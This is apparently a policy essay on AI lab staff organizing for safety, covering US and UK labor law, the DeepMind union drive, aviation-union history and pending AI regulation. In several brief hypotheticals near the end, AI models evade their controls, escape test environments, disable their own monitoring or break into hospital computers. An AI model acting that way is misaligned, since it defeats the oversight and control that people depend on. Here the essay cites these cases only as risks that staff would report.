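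### Team leads and professors

The NLRA excludes supervisors, who use independent judgment in tasks such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the labor board applied this definition to nurses at a Michigan hospital. It found that most nurses who permanently ran a shift and assigned staff to patients were supervisors. Nurses who took turns running a shift were not, because the hospital had not shown that they did it regularly enough.

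Many senior AI researchers resemble the permanent shift leaders. A researcher who decides which of eight colleagues will work on which experiment may be a supervisor, even if she spends most of her week writing code. Someone who coordinates a project for two months and then rejoins the team probably isn't. The employer has to prove that a person is a supervisor, and a job title like "team lead" is weak evidence.

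Supervisors are excluded from the NLRA's protections as well as from union votes. An employee who signs a petition about working conditions usually has some protection under the NLRA, but the company can generally fire a supervisor for signing the same petition. If senior staff are the most worried about AI, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic thinks, then many of the most worried staff are among the least protected.

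A separate rule excludes managers, and it could cause a union more trouble as the union becomes more successful. In *Yeshiva* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they controlled what it taught, whom it admitted and how it graded. In industrial terms, the Court said, they determined "the product to be produced". AI researchers do something similar when they choose what a model learns and which requests it refuses.

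The Court also said that engineers who lead a project for a team of professionals usually remain employees. Most AI staff probably resemble them, since they work on projects that somebody else has approved. But if a union won its members a binding vote on every release, the company could argue that they had become managers like the professors and had lost their right to a union. Asking for each employee's right to refuse unsafe work would carry less of this risk, because declining a task isn't managing the company.

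### What strikers risk

American employers can usually hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions. The rule comes from *Mackay Radio* (1938). During a strike in 1935, a telegraph company brought operators to San Francisco from other cities, and five of them wanted to stay. The company then refused to take back five strikers. The Supreme Court ordered it to reinstate them because it had singled them out for their union activity. But the Court added that the company had no duty to send the replacements home to make room for strikers, and employers have relied on that remark ever since.

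Strikers who are permanently replaced have not legally been fired. They get their jobs back when suitable openings appear, but that may take years, and a researcher could miss equity vesting dates while she waits.

There is an exception when people strike because the employer has broken labor law, for instance by firing an organizer. The employer must then take them back when the strike ends, even if it has to let their replacements go. A careful union would therefore document every violation before a walkout.

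Airlines can also replace striking pilots under the Railway Labor Act. Continental Airlines kept flying through a long pilots' strike in the 1980s by using replacements and pilots who crossed the picket line. Top AI researchers are harder to replace than pilots, so *Mackay* matters more to the engineers who work with them.

The law gives no such protection to employees who stay on the job but deliberately do less work. In *Elk Lumber* (1950), the labor board let an employer fire men who had loaded railcars more slowly because they disliked a pay cut. American researchers who tried the secret "research strike" that some DeepMind staff have discussed could lose their jobs, with no right to be recalled.

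### Criticizing the product

Workers can also lose protection by attacking what their employer sells. In 1949, during a contract dispute, some technicians at Jefferson Standard, a broadcaster in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out thousands of leaflets. The leaflets complained that the company's television programs were dull and didn't mention the dispute. The company fired ten technicians. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firings, calling the leaflets a "sharp, public, disparaging attack" on the company's product.

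A safety campaign at an AI company would consist largely of such attacks. If three engineers tell a newspaper that their employer's new model is dangerous, they are disparaging its product, whatever their motives. The law would be more likely to protect them if they connected the danger to their own working conditions, for example by saying that the company had cut the testing team in half and disciplined people who objected.

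Staff who publicize a safety risk may not be protected from firing even if they tie it to a working condition. In 2011, workers at a group of Jimmy John's sandwich shops in Minnesota wanted paid sick leave. They put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one, and asked customers to spot the difference. The owner fired six of them. The labor board sided with the workers, but a federal appeals court ruled for the owner in 2017. The posters concerned both a working condition and a risk to the public, roughly as an AI union's leaflets would.

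Whistleblower laws fill only part of this gap, because they protect only disclosures made to certain recipients about certain harms, while a union that wants public support has to speak to the general public.

### Danger at work

Under Section 502 of the NLRA, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike, so they can walk out even if their contract bans strikes. This protection resembles a captain's right to stay at the gate, but it covers only danger at the place where the employees work.

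In *Gateway Coal* (1974), the Supreme Court also held that an honest fear is not enough to justify a walkout under section 502. Workers need objective evidence that the workplace was abnormally dangerous at the time. The case came from a Pennsylvania coal mine where, in 1971, the flow of fresh air fell to less than half its normal level and foremen had written false readings in the logbook. The miners refused to work under two of those foremen when the company brought them back.

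An AI model that could help someone make a weapon might endanger the whole world, including the people who trained it, but it would not make their office more dangerous than any other workplace nearby. Section 502 would help staff if a robot in the lab started injuring people, but it would rarely help with the risks that worry AI researchers most.

### Employees on visas

Foreign employees have the same rights under the NLRA as their colleagues, and under immigration rules, joining a strike does not by itself end an H-1B worker's legal status. Before an employer can sponsor a new H-1B worker, it must declare that there is no strike in the relevant occupation at the workplace, so a company could not easily use these visas to replace striking researchers.

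An employee on a sponsored visa who loses her job has 60 days to find a new sponsor, but a labor board case can take years. An employee from India who has spent a decade waiting for permanent residence might win her case long after she has had to leave the country, so she has good reason to let a citizen sign the letter first.

### Why a union could still work in the United States

Matt Bruenig, a labor lawyer who used to work for the labor board, is more hopeful. After a writer on AI safety described several of these obstacles, Bruenig largely disagreed in a thread on X, and the writer came to think a union was possible.

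The law lets a company agree to negotiate about releases, and a union with enough bargaining power could win that agreement by giving up some pay. If researchers can credibly ask for a 10 percent raise, they can offer to take 5 percent and a guarantee of outside testing. The company's lawyers could say that the law doesn't require it to discuss testing, but it would still have to bargain over the raise.

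Ordinary union contracts also deal with much of what employees fear. Most American workers can be fired without a stated reason, but a contract can require "just cause", which means the company has to justify a dismissal to an arbitrator. A contract can also give visa holders longer notice and more time to find a new sponsor, or let stock keep vesting during a strike. The company would have to negotiate over all of these because they are terms of employment. These protections would make it easier for staff to report a bad test result, even if the contract didn't cover AI policy.

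Staff don't need to win a union election to get some protection. The NLRB describes its job as protecting private-sector employees who join together "with or without a union". The classic example is *Washington Aluminum* (1962), in which seven machinists with no union walked out together on a bitterly cold morning after the furnace broke down. The company fired them, and the Supreme Court ruled that it had to take them back.

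Labor law can also protect political activity that employees undertake together. In *Eastex* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a union newsletter that criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, because employees may seek better conditions from lawmakers as well as from their employer. AI staff who campaigned together for a whistleblower law would have a strong claim to the same protection. Their claim would be weaker if they signed a letter asking the government to slow AI down to save humanity, since the Court warned that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees.

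One employee's action can sometimes count as group action if she is trying to get her colleagues to act or is raising a complaint they share. OnLabor (2023), a labor law blog, reported that the board had broadened its definition of concerted activity and rolled back a narrower ruling from 2019. An engineer who objects at a staff meeting that the night shift can't monitor a training run properly has a better chance of protection under the broader definition, though she would be safer if a colleague objected with her.

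### What the current labor board has changed

These protections depend on who runs the board. President Trump dismissed a Democratic member in January 2025, which left too few members to decide cases for most of the year. The board now has a quorum and a Republican majority. Its general counsel, Crystal Carey, issued a memorandum in August 2026 that targeted Biden-era precedents, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*.

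The majority has already begun to reverse them. It first dropped a set of tests that gave workers some leeway if they lost their temper during protected activity, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports. An AI researcher who swears at a vice president in an argument over working conditions is therefore easier to discipline than she was a year or two ago.

In its 2023 *Cemex* decision, the board ruled that it could often order an employer who broke the law during a union election campaign to bargain without a new vote. A federal appeals court rejected that rule in March 2026, according to OnLabor. That court covers four states, not including California, where most frontier AI staff work. But the board could abandon the rule everywhere.

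Enforcement may also have become harder to get. Boyle (2026), in *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints*, argues that the agency has too few staff and has made complaints harder to submit. The article appeared in The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine with little sympathy for the administration. Any added difficulty matters, though, because an employee has only six months to file a charge. The three people OpenAI fired on October 1 would have until about the start of April 2027 to file.

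Student workers at Stanford withdrew their petition for a union election because they feared the board would use their case to overturn a 2016 decision that gave student workers at private universities the right to bargain. AI staff could face a similar risk. If researchers at one company petitioned for an election and the company argued that they were managers, a hostile board could extend *Yeshiva* to researchers at other companies too. Concerted activity without a union carries less of that risk, so for now it may be the better way to start in the United States.

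### The Google DeepMind union drive

The London drive began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons. The formal request for recognition came in May 2026, a week after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems. The employees joined the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for tech workers, and want the CWU and Unite, a large general union, to represent them jointly.

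The CWU asked its own members at DeepMind whether to seek recognition, and 98 percent said yes. Headlines that month saying DeepMind's staff had voted to unionize were not quite accurate. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, points out that there had been no vote among the staff as a whole. The union did not say how many members took part. If 150 voted, for example, the 147 who said yes would be about 15 percent of the 1,000 people the union hoped to represent. Members were also likely to favor recognition because they had already chosen to join the union.

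The unions' letter gave the company ten working days to recognize them or agree to mediated talks. On May 19 DeepMind refused recognition but offered to talk through Acas, a public body that helps settle workplace disputes, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

The unions thought the talks went badly. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said management had sent human resources staff who treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to employees on both sides. On November 12 the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognize a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays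 a report in WIRED, says the application asked the committee to confirm that the unions had enough support for a ballot.

The committee may first have to settle who can vote. The same CWU branch is seeking recognition for the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff, who help to run Wikipedia. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the two sides there could not agree on whether to include managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing to decide who was in the group. The published figures for DeepMind suggest its group is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office.

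British law has no general rule like *Oakwood* or *Yeshiva* that excludes supervisors and managers. A research lead at DeepMind could therefore be in the bargaining unit, and she would not lose the right to a union because she was consulted about releases. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain influence through a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews. Winning such a seat would not weaken a British union's legal position, as it might an American union's.

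The vote has also become easier to win. A union used to need yes votes from at least 40 percent of everyone eligible, or 480 people in an office of 1,200. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that threshold. Steinhorn reports that the unions will win if more people vote yes than no, though the organizers hope more than half the office will take part. A union that won by 130 votes to 120 would have its legal rights but very little ability to threaten a strike.

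The same reform also gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross, where DeepMind is based.

DeepMind's managers have opposed the drive fairly gently. Employees told Steinhorn that the company first argued that unions were undemocratic, which persuaded few people, and that managers became more timid after Sofia Liguori resigned and published her contract. The organizers avoid having a public leader, an idea they took partly from Serbia's student protest movement. This makes it harder for the company to single anyone out, but it could become awkward once somebody has to negotiate and sign an agreement.

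As of early December nobody had reported a result, or even a date for the ballot.

### What Google would have to negotiate

The staff have asked for much more than a union normally would. They want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Gizmodo reports that they also want stronger whistleblower protections.

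When the company turned down the unions in May, it told AFP that they wanted recognition "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), but nothing on the staff's list is about those subjects.

DeepMind is right about the law. Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which sets the rules on compulsory recognition, defines collective bargaining as negotiations relating to "pay, hours and holidays", unless the two sides agree on something wider. This is much narrower than the American list. A US company would have to negotiate over protection for people who report hazards, but DeepMind could win an argument in London by saying that the subject wasn't pay, hours or holidays.

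The ballot would still matter, because the union could use the subjects it could bargain over as leverage for the ones it wanted. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has not had layoffs in years. If a pay dispute drove some of them to a rival, the company might decide that a right to refuse military projects, which it can agree to at any time, was a cheaper concession than higher pay.

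Recognition would also let a union in Britain appoint safety representatives under regulations from 1977. These representatives may investigate hazards and the causes of accidents at the workplace, and the employer has to give them paid time to do it. Parliament had scaffolding and machinery in mind, and a company would argue that a model's escape from a test environment isn't a workplace accident. Still, the representatives have a legal right to investigate that AI employees in the United States seem to lack, and a willing employer could extend it to models without a new law.

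### Striking in Britain

British unions can lawfully strike over more subjects than employers can be compelled to bargain over. A union can call a strike if it holds a proper strike ballot, gives notice and the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. It doesn't need recognition first, so the CWU's members at DeepMind could in principle strike before the recognition ballot or even after losing it. The company could not lawfully dismiss them for joining such a strike, nor could it permanently replace them, which *Mackay* would allow in the United States.

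The best guide to framing the staff's demands is a 1977 Court of Appeal case about a broadcasting union that planned to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The court blocked the action because it was a political protest and not a dispute about employment. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, said the union might have had a lawful dispute if it had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused.

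DeepMind's organizers have asked for something very similar. A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract would probably be unlawful, like the one against the BBC. A strike for a contract term that let employees decline military work would have a much better chance of being lawful, but that isn't certain. Another senior judge warned in 1982 that a union cannot turn some other dispute into one about employment merely by demanding a contract term about it, and Parliament has since tightened the definition of a lawful dispute.

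This table gives the likely answers for several demands. Where no court has ruled on the point, they are only estimates.

| Demand | Must a US company negotiate over it? | Must a UK company, after compulsory recognition? | Could UK staff lawfully strike for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No punishment for reporting a hazard | Yes | No | Yes |
| A right to refuse projects on ethical grounds | Probably | No | Probably |
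| Three weeks of testing before each release | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| An end to military contracts | No | No | Probably not |

British law also gives more protection to a single employee who refuses to do something dangerous. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In a 1999 case about a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, the appeal tribunal accepted that "other persons" could include the restaurant's customers. Section 502 would not protect an American cook in the same position, because it concerns danger to the staff.

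An AI engineer could try the chef's argument. If she refused to switch on a model that was already breaking into hospital computers, she would probably be protected. But most warnings about AI concern harm that might come later. If she refused to help train a model that might be able to break into those computers next year, the company would reasonably argue that the danger was not imminent.

### Military contracts and catastrophic risk

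The London drive is mainly about who uses Google's technology. If the unions win, staff intend to demand that the company withdraw from its agreements with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) shows that even Liguori, the drive's best-known supporter, resigned over current military contracts rather than fears of an AI apocalypse.

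The drive is therefore good evidence that AI researchers will join a union over something other than money, but much weaker evidence that they would join one to prevent an accident. A military contract is public and has a date and a named customer, so employees can object to it without settling any technical question. They would have to agree on how dangerous a model was before objecting to it, and they might be criticizing safeguards their own colleagues had built.

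The demands would also work differently. A right to refuse mainly protects the conscience of the person who uses it. If 50 of 1,200 employees decline a military project, they avoid taking part in something they think is wrong, but management gives the work to the other 1,150, and the project goes ahead unless the 50 have rare skills. That may be a reasonable result for someone who mainly wants to avoid complicity, but it achieves almost nothing for someone who fears that a model will escape its controls, because the model is just as dangerous whoever trained it. By contrast, when a captain refuses to fly, the plane stays on the ground until someone has dealt with the problem or another qualified captain accepts the plane.

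A right to refuse could still serve both purposes if the union wrote it carefully. The contract could define "ethical grounds" to include a belief that a model had not been tested properly, and require management to record the reason for each refusal and show it to whoever took over the task. Similarly, some American nurses who think an assignment is unsafe fill in an objection form to warn the hospital and leave a record in case a patient is harmed. A safety committee at an AI company would find it hard to overlook thirty such forms about one training run.

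The organizers hope to give staff at OpenAI and Anthropic a model to follow for unionizing in Britain. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic already like the idea of organizing, partly because they worry about corporate governance that would concentrate power. But the employee also thinks Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to their chief executive. Both companies have London offices, where staff could use Britain's strike rules, but most of their researchers work in California. A London strike could therefore embarrass either company without stopping its main training runs.

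## Which institutions would have to come first

A union at DeepMind could put pressure on only one company. ALPA also negotiates with individual airlines, but it can take a complaint to the FAA, which can write a rule for every airline. This is the best argument for creating a regulator, an investigator and protected ways to report before anyone organizes AI staff, because without those institutions nobody would have to respond when staff raised an alarm.

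Aviation history supports only part of this argument. The US government began licensing pilots five years before pilots founded ALPA, but the independent investigator and the confidential reporting programs came decades later, and ALPA had campaigned for the investigator. If AI staff wait to organize until all these institutions exist, Congress may design them without staff input.

### Somebody who has to answer

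Suppose pilots keep warning that a cockpit alarm sounds too late, and their airline ignores them. If a crash follows, the National Transportation Safety Board can recommend a fix, and federal law requires the Department of Transportation to reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refuses, the pilots' union can take the written refusal to Congress. If the FAA proposes a rule instead, it has to invite public comments and respond to the important ones, or a court may strike the rule down. By contrast, when thirteen current and former AI employees published their warning in June 2024, no company was required to reply.

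A regulator can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful. If ALPA wins extra rest for FedEx's pilots, FedEx has to pay for it and UPS doesn't. When the FAA adopted Part 117, every US passenger airline had to follow the same rest rules, so none of them lost business to a less careful American rival. If a union won three weeks of testing at Anthropic, management would object that OpenAI didn't have to do the same. If the law required three weeks of testing at every lab, the union could concentrate on whether its own employer did the tests properly, which staff are well placed to judge.

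This explains why pilot unions are effective now. It is less useful as advice about what to do first, because somebody has to campaign to create the regulator and the investigator.

### What existed before ALPA

| Year | What was new | ALPA's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Federal pilot licenses and accident inquiries | None (it did not exist yet) |
| 1931 | ALPA | Airline pilots founded it |
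| 1938 | Air Safety Board, a separate body to investigate accidents | Lobbied for the law that created it |
| 1940 | End of the separate board | Lobbied against this and lost |
| 1958 | The FAA | Secondary; midair collisions were the main cause |
| 1967 | The NTSB | Had wanted an independent board since the 1940s |
| 1976 | NASA's confidential reporting program | Secondary; the crash of TWA Flight 514 was the main cause |
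| 1997 | FAA guidance for airlines' own confidential programs | Pilot unions had helped to run the early ones |

American pilots won a safety concession before the government regulated flying. In July 1919, the Post Office fired two airmail pilots who had refused to take off in fog, and their colleagues stopped work. Within days, the Post Office agreed that people at the airfield, rather than officials in Washington, would decide whether the weather was good enough to fly. Like Alexander's dozen researchers, the pilots were so few that they were hard to replace.

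The Air Commerce Act of 1926 then put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and investigating accidents. Much of the industry had asked for federal rules because passengers were reluctant to trust a business in which anyone could fly any aircraft. But the new rules did not end the pressure on pilots to fly in bad weather, which ALPA remembers as "pilot pushing". The union has reasons to exaggerate how bad its early years were, but pilots would have had less need to found it if the regulator had solved the problem.

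The department was also in a poor position to investigate itself. In May 1935 a TWA airliner crashed in Missouri, killing Senator Bronson Cutting and four other people. The department's investigators mostly blamed the airline, but a Senate committee later blamed the radio beacons that the department ran to guide airliners.

Congress responded with the *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938*, which created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. One member had to be a working airline pilot when the president nominated him. ALPA had lobbied for the act, and this seat is the clearest early sign of its influence. The union also had a financial reason to support the law, because it made airlines follow a 1934 decision that gave pilots a large share of the gains from faster planes.

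The board lasted only two years. According to Time's *Transport* (1938), Senator Pat McCarran had made sure the president could not dismiss most members of the new aviation authority without a reason such as inefficiency. President Roosevelt got around the members' independence by reorganizing the agencies, and gave the safety board's work to a new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also controlled airlines' routes and fares. ALPA lobbied against the plan. Two months after it took effect, an airliner crashed near Lovettsville, Virginia, killing all 25 people aboard and ending 17 months without a fatal US airline crash. The reorganization was probably too recent to have caused the crash.

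Pilots did not get the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) until 1967, and it did not become fully independent of the Department of Transportation until 1975. Their union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), had been right early about the need for it, but its campaign probably wasn't decisive, because Congress created the NTSB while reorganizing transport as a whole.

In aviation, the regulator came before the pilots' union, but only by five years, and it was weak. Europe already has an AI regulator that is about as strong.

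### What AI regulators can do now

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the closest thing to an FAA for AI. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a danger, and employees can send it confidential tips online.

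The EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A model that a company trains and uses only in its San Francisco offices might not be covered at all. If companies keep their most capable models for internal use, as some employees have suggested, the strongest regulator could have little power over the models that most worry staff.

Britain has no AI regulator. Its AI Security Institute has excellent testers, but they examine models under voluntary agreements and cannot demand access or stop a release. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on principles before Britain writes its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

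California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York is setting up an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires an official to approve a frontier model before its release.

The federal government has more power over model releases than its laws suggest. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, disclaimed any mandatory licensing of models, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's later actions amount to a licensing system. The White House initially shared details of its voluntary security framework with only a handful of companies, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish those details (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress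 AI focus*). In December, the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

These demands may make companies more careful, but they are nearly useless to an engineer who wants to refuse an order, because she can't cite a rule she isn't allowed to read, and the White House can drop it at any time.

### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills would replace this informal system with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models. The bills would not override stronger state laws.

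The best known is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the July version, which would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day.

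This would give staff someone who had to act on what they reported. An engineer who saw a model evading its controls could tell the verifier, and the secretary could halt the training within days. But the engineer would need protection from being fired for reporting it. A June draft of the bill included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Trahan's summary of the July bill lists none.

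The July bill's safety standard is also lenient toward companies. It would accept a developer's precautions if they ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A company that sincerely expects to cure cancer could therefore justify a great deal of danger. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this flexibility to writing technical standards into law, because the technology and the best practices keep changing. That is reasonable if the verifiers are strict, which depends largely on who picks and pays them.

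The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in October shows how easily such a system could become weaker. Its evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license or have to meet any standard. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give the department's judgment no special weight. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

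In June, Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous releases. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's October draft bill did not include everything it wanted and promised to revise part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering the draft even as a starting point was a bad sign. Anthropic has some reason to fear an official with broad powers, since the administration had already labeled it a supply chain risk. But the draft gives staff reason to be cautious about counting on their employer to lobby for a strong regulator.

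The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Department's AI center could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

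As far as the published summaries show, no bill reserves a seat for working AI engineers like the one pilots got in 1938. All bills in the current Congress lapse in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs and could add such a seat then.

### The five functions without the institutions

AI lab staff could attempt most of a pilot union's safety work today, though with far less protection than pilots have. The table lists only the institutions that apply to AI companies.

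| Function | Institution it needs | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Could staff act without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe work | Safety rules the company can't waive, and protection for people who insist on them | Partly: California holds companies to safety plans they write themselves | Partly: the AI Act sets duties, but no specific right to refuse | Only in serious and imminent danger | Yes, at the risk of dismissal |
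| Reporting hazards | A protected channel to someone who can order a fix | Partly: covers some staff and some dangers | Mostly: the AI Office | Partly: general whistleblower law, no AI regulator | Yes, through a private service |
| Joining investigations | An independent investigator that invites staff | No | No | No | Only if the company agrees |
| Shaping rules | A regulator that can make binding rules | Partly: some states | Yes | No | Yes, by lobbying lawmakers |
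| Bargaining over safety | Union recognition and a duty to negotiate | Yes for working conditions, probably not for releases | Varies by country | Only pay, hours and holidays | Yes, if they are hard to replace |

The argument that institutions must come first is strongest for investigations, because nobody can join an inquiry that doesn't exist, and a company that investigates itself will not usually invite its critics. The argument is weakest for shaping rules, because people can lobby for a regulator before one exists.

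### Starting with the regulator

A strong regulator could do the most without help from staff. It could make every company run the same tests, fine those that refused, and stop a model that failed. OpenAI's engineers couldn't do any of this to Anthropic, however well they organized.

Companies that expect to lose money or secrets would oppose a regulator. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry had already resisted the June draft's audits and data sharing. Others would object to giving any administration the power to decide which company may release a model. The regulator could also be set up too late, or know too little to ask the right questions.

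The regulator could also come to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate, which economists call capture. All three bills put it in Commerce, a department whose main job is to help American business. The 1926 law also put aviation regulation in Commerce, which had to promote flying while policing it. The Civil Aeronautics Board later protected established airlines by letting no new major carrier enter between 1938 and 1978.

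ALPA liked that arrangement. Its *Legislative and Political Report* recounts that when Congress moved to abolish the board, the union objected that new, nonunion airlines would be able to compete. The 1978 law removed control over routes and fares but left safety rules and pilot licensing in place (Library of Congress 2022). An AI staff body could also come to defend a regulator because it kept competitors out.

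AI companies could gain control more quietly, by helping to decide how the regulator measures danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on these grounds, calling it "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" because evaluations and audits are of little use until someone has developed sound ways to measure the risk. The government would have to develop those methods with the companies it was measuring. An engineer at one of those companies who had seen a test fail could point out that the proposed version was too easy, if she could do so safely.

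Boeing is the most discouraging example for both sides. The FAA lets some of the company's own engineers check its designs on the agency's behalf because it lacks the staff to check everything itself. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Two crashes of that model killed 346 people, even though Boeing had a regulator and many of its engineers belonged to a union, SPEEA. These engineers resemble AI staff more closely than pilots do.

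The Boeing case means that AI staff would need someone outside the company to receive their warnings, especially if the regulator relied on company employees for its information. Regulators and unions may still have been useful, since Boeing's planes might have been worse without them.

### Starting with protected reports

A confidential reporting program would be the easiest of the three to create. NASA's began about eight months after NASA and the FAA agreed in 1975 to set it up, and it did not need a new regulator or a union election. If 10,000 AI staff sent in 1,000 reports a year, a handful of analysts could read them all.

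A university or national laboratory with no power to punish companies would be a better recipient for the reports than the Commerce Department. Commerce already has a team that tests models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the pending bills would give the department power to punish companies. Employees might hesitate to confess their own mistakes to it, as pilots once hesitated to confess to the FAA. The university or laboratory could warn every company about a fault without naming the one where an employee found it.

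Companies would object that reports could expose trade secrets. The concern would be reasonable, because thieves would want a database of ways to defeat AI safeguards. The program would need good security, and analysts would have to leave some technical details out of what they published.

The program could also collect good warnings that nobody acted on, as happened before the 2025 collision near Washington, and at first no regulator would back it. Its reports could still show which problems recurred at several companies, which would help lawmakers decide what powers a regulator should have. If analysts received 40 separate reports of models disabling their own monitoring, Congress would no longer have to rely on each company's account of its own failures.

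### Starting with staff

British pilots organized before anyone was obliged to negotiate with them. They founded their union, BALPA, in 1937, and the main airline, Imperial Airways, refused to recognize it. Robert Perkins, a member of Parliament and the union's vice-president, raised the pilots' complaints in the House of Commons, and the government set up an inquiry. Its report in 1938 criticized the airline's managing director for his unwillingness to listen or negotiate, and he soon left, less than a year after Perkins first raised the complaints.

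A similar group of AI staff from several companies could tell lawmakers which safeguards work, find lawyers for fired employees, and campaign for the other institutions. It could not make a rival company follow a rule, and it would still need someone else to check its claims.

Management would be the main opponent. The group might also fail because its members wanted different things, or because automation made them easier to replace before they had won anything lasting.

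A company might also try to take over the group instead of fighting it. In the 1930s, ALPA had to compete with a company union at TWA, a pilots' association that suited management. US law now forbids employers to dominate or finance a labor organization, but a friendly AI company could gain similar influence legally. It could promote the group's most effective critics into management, or have its chief executive sign all the group's letters until they no longer contained any demands. Offering a safety council that made no decisions might also satisfy enough staff to stop an organizing drive, though lawyers could challenge the council if it dealt with working conditions.

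The staff group would benefit from funding itself. If 1,000 AI staff each gave 1 percent of a $400,000 salary, the group would have $4 million a year and would not need the companies' money. It could also publish how it chose its leaders and bar from office anyone with the power to fire members.

Protected reporting seems the best of these three starting points because it would require the least agreement and would produce evidence that both a regulator and a union could use. But there is no good reason to build the institutions strictly one after another. Congress is writing its bills now, and the 1938 pilot's seat suggests that workers do better when they are organized before lawmakers finish.

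### A professional body that is not a union

Researchers who dislike the idea of a union could start with a professional body, such as the proposed Machine Learning Workers for Responsible AI. Managers could join it, even though US labor law keeps many of them out of unions. The Frontier Model Forum already helps AI companies share safety information, but its members are the companies, so an employee whose manager had hidden a test result could hardly report it there.

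Scientists have influenced governments this way before. In late 1945, researchers who had worked on the atomic bomb formed a federation and lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge instead. Although the scientists had unusual prestige just after the war, they did not prevent an arms race.

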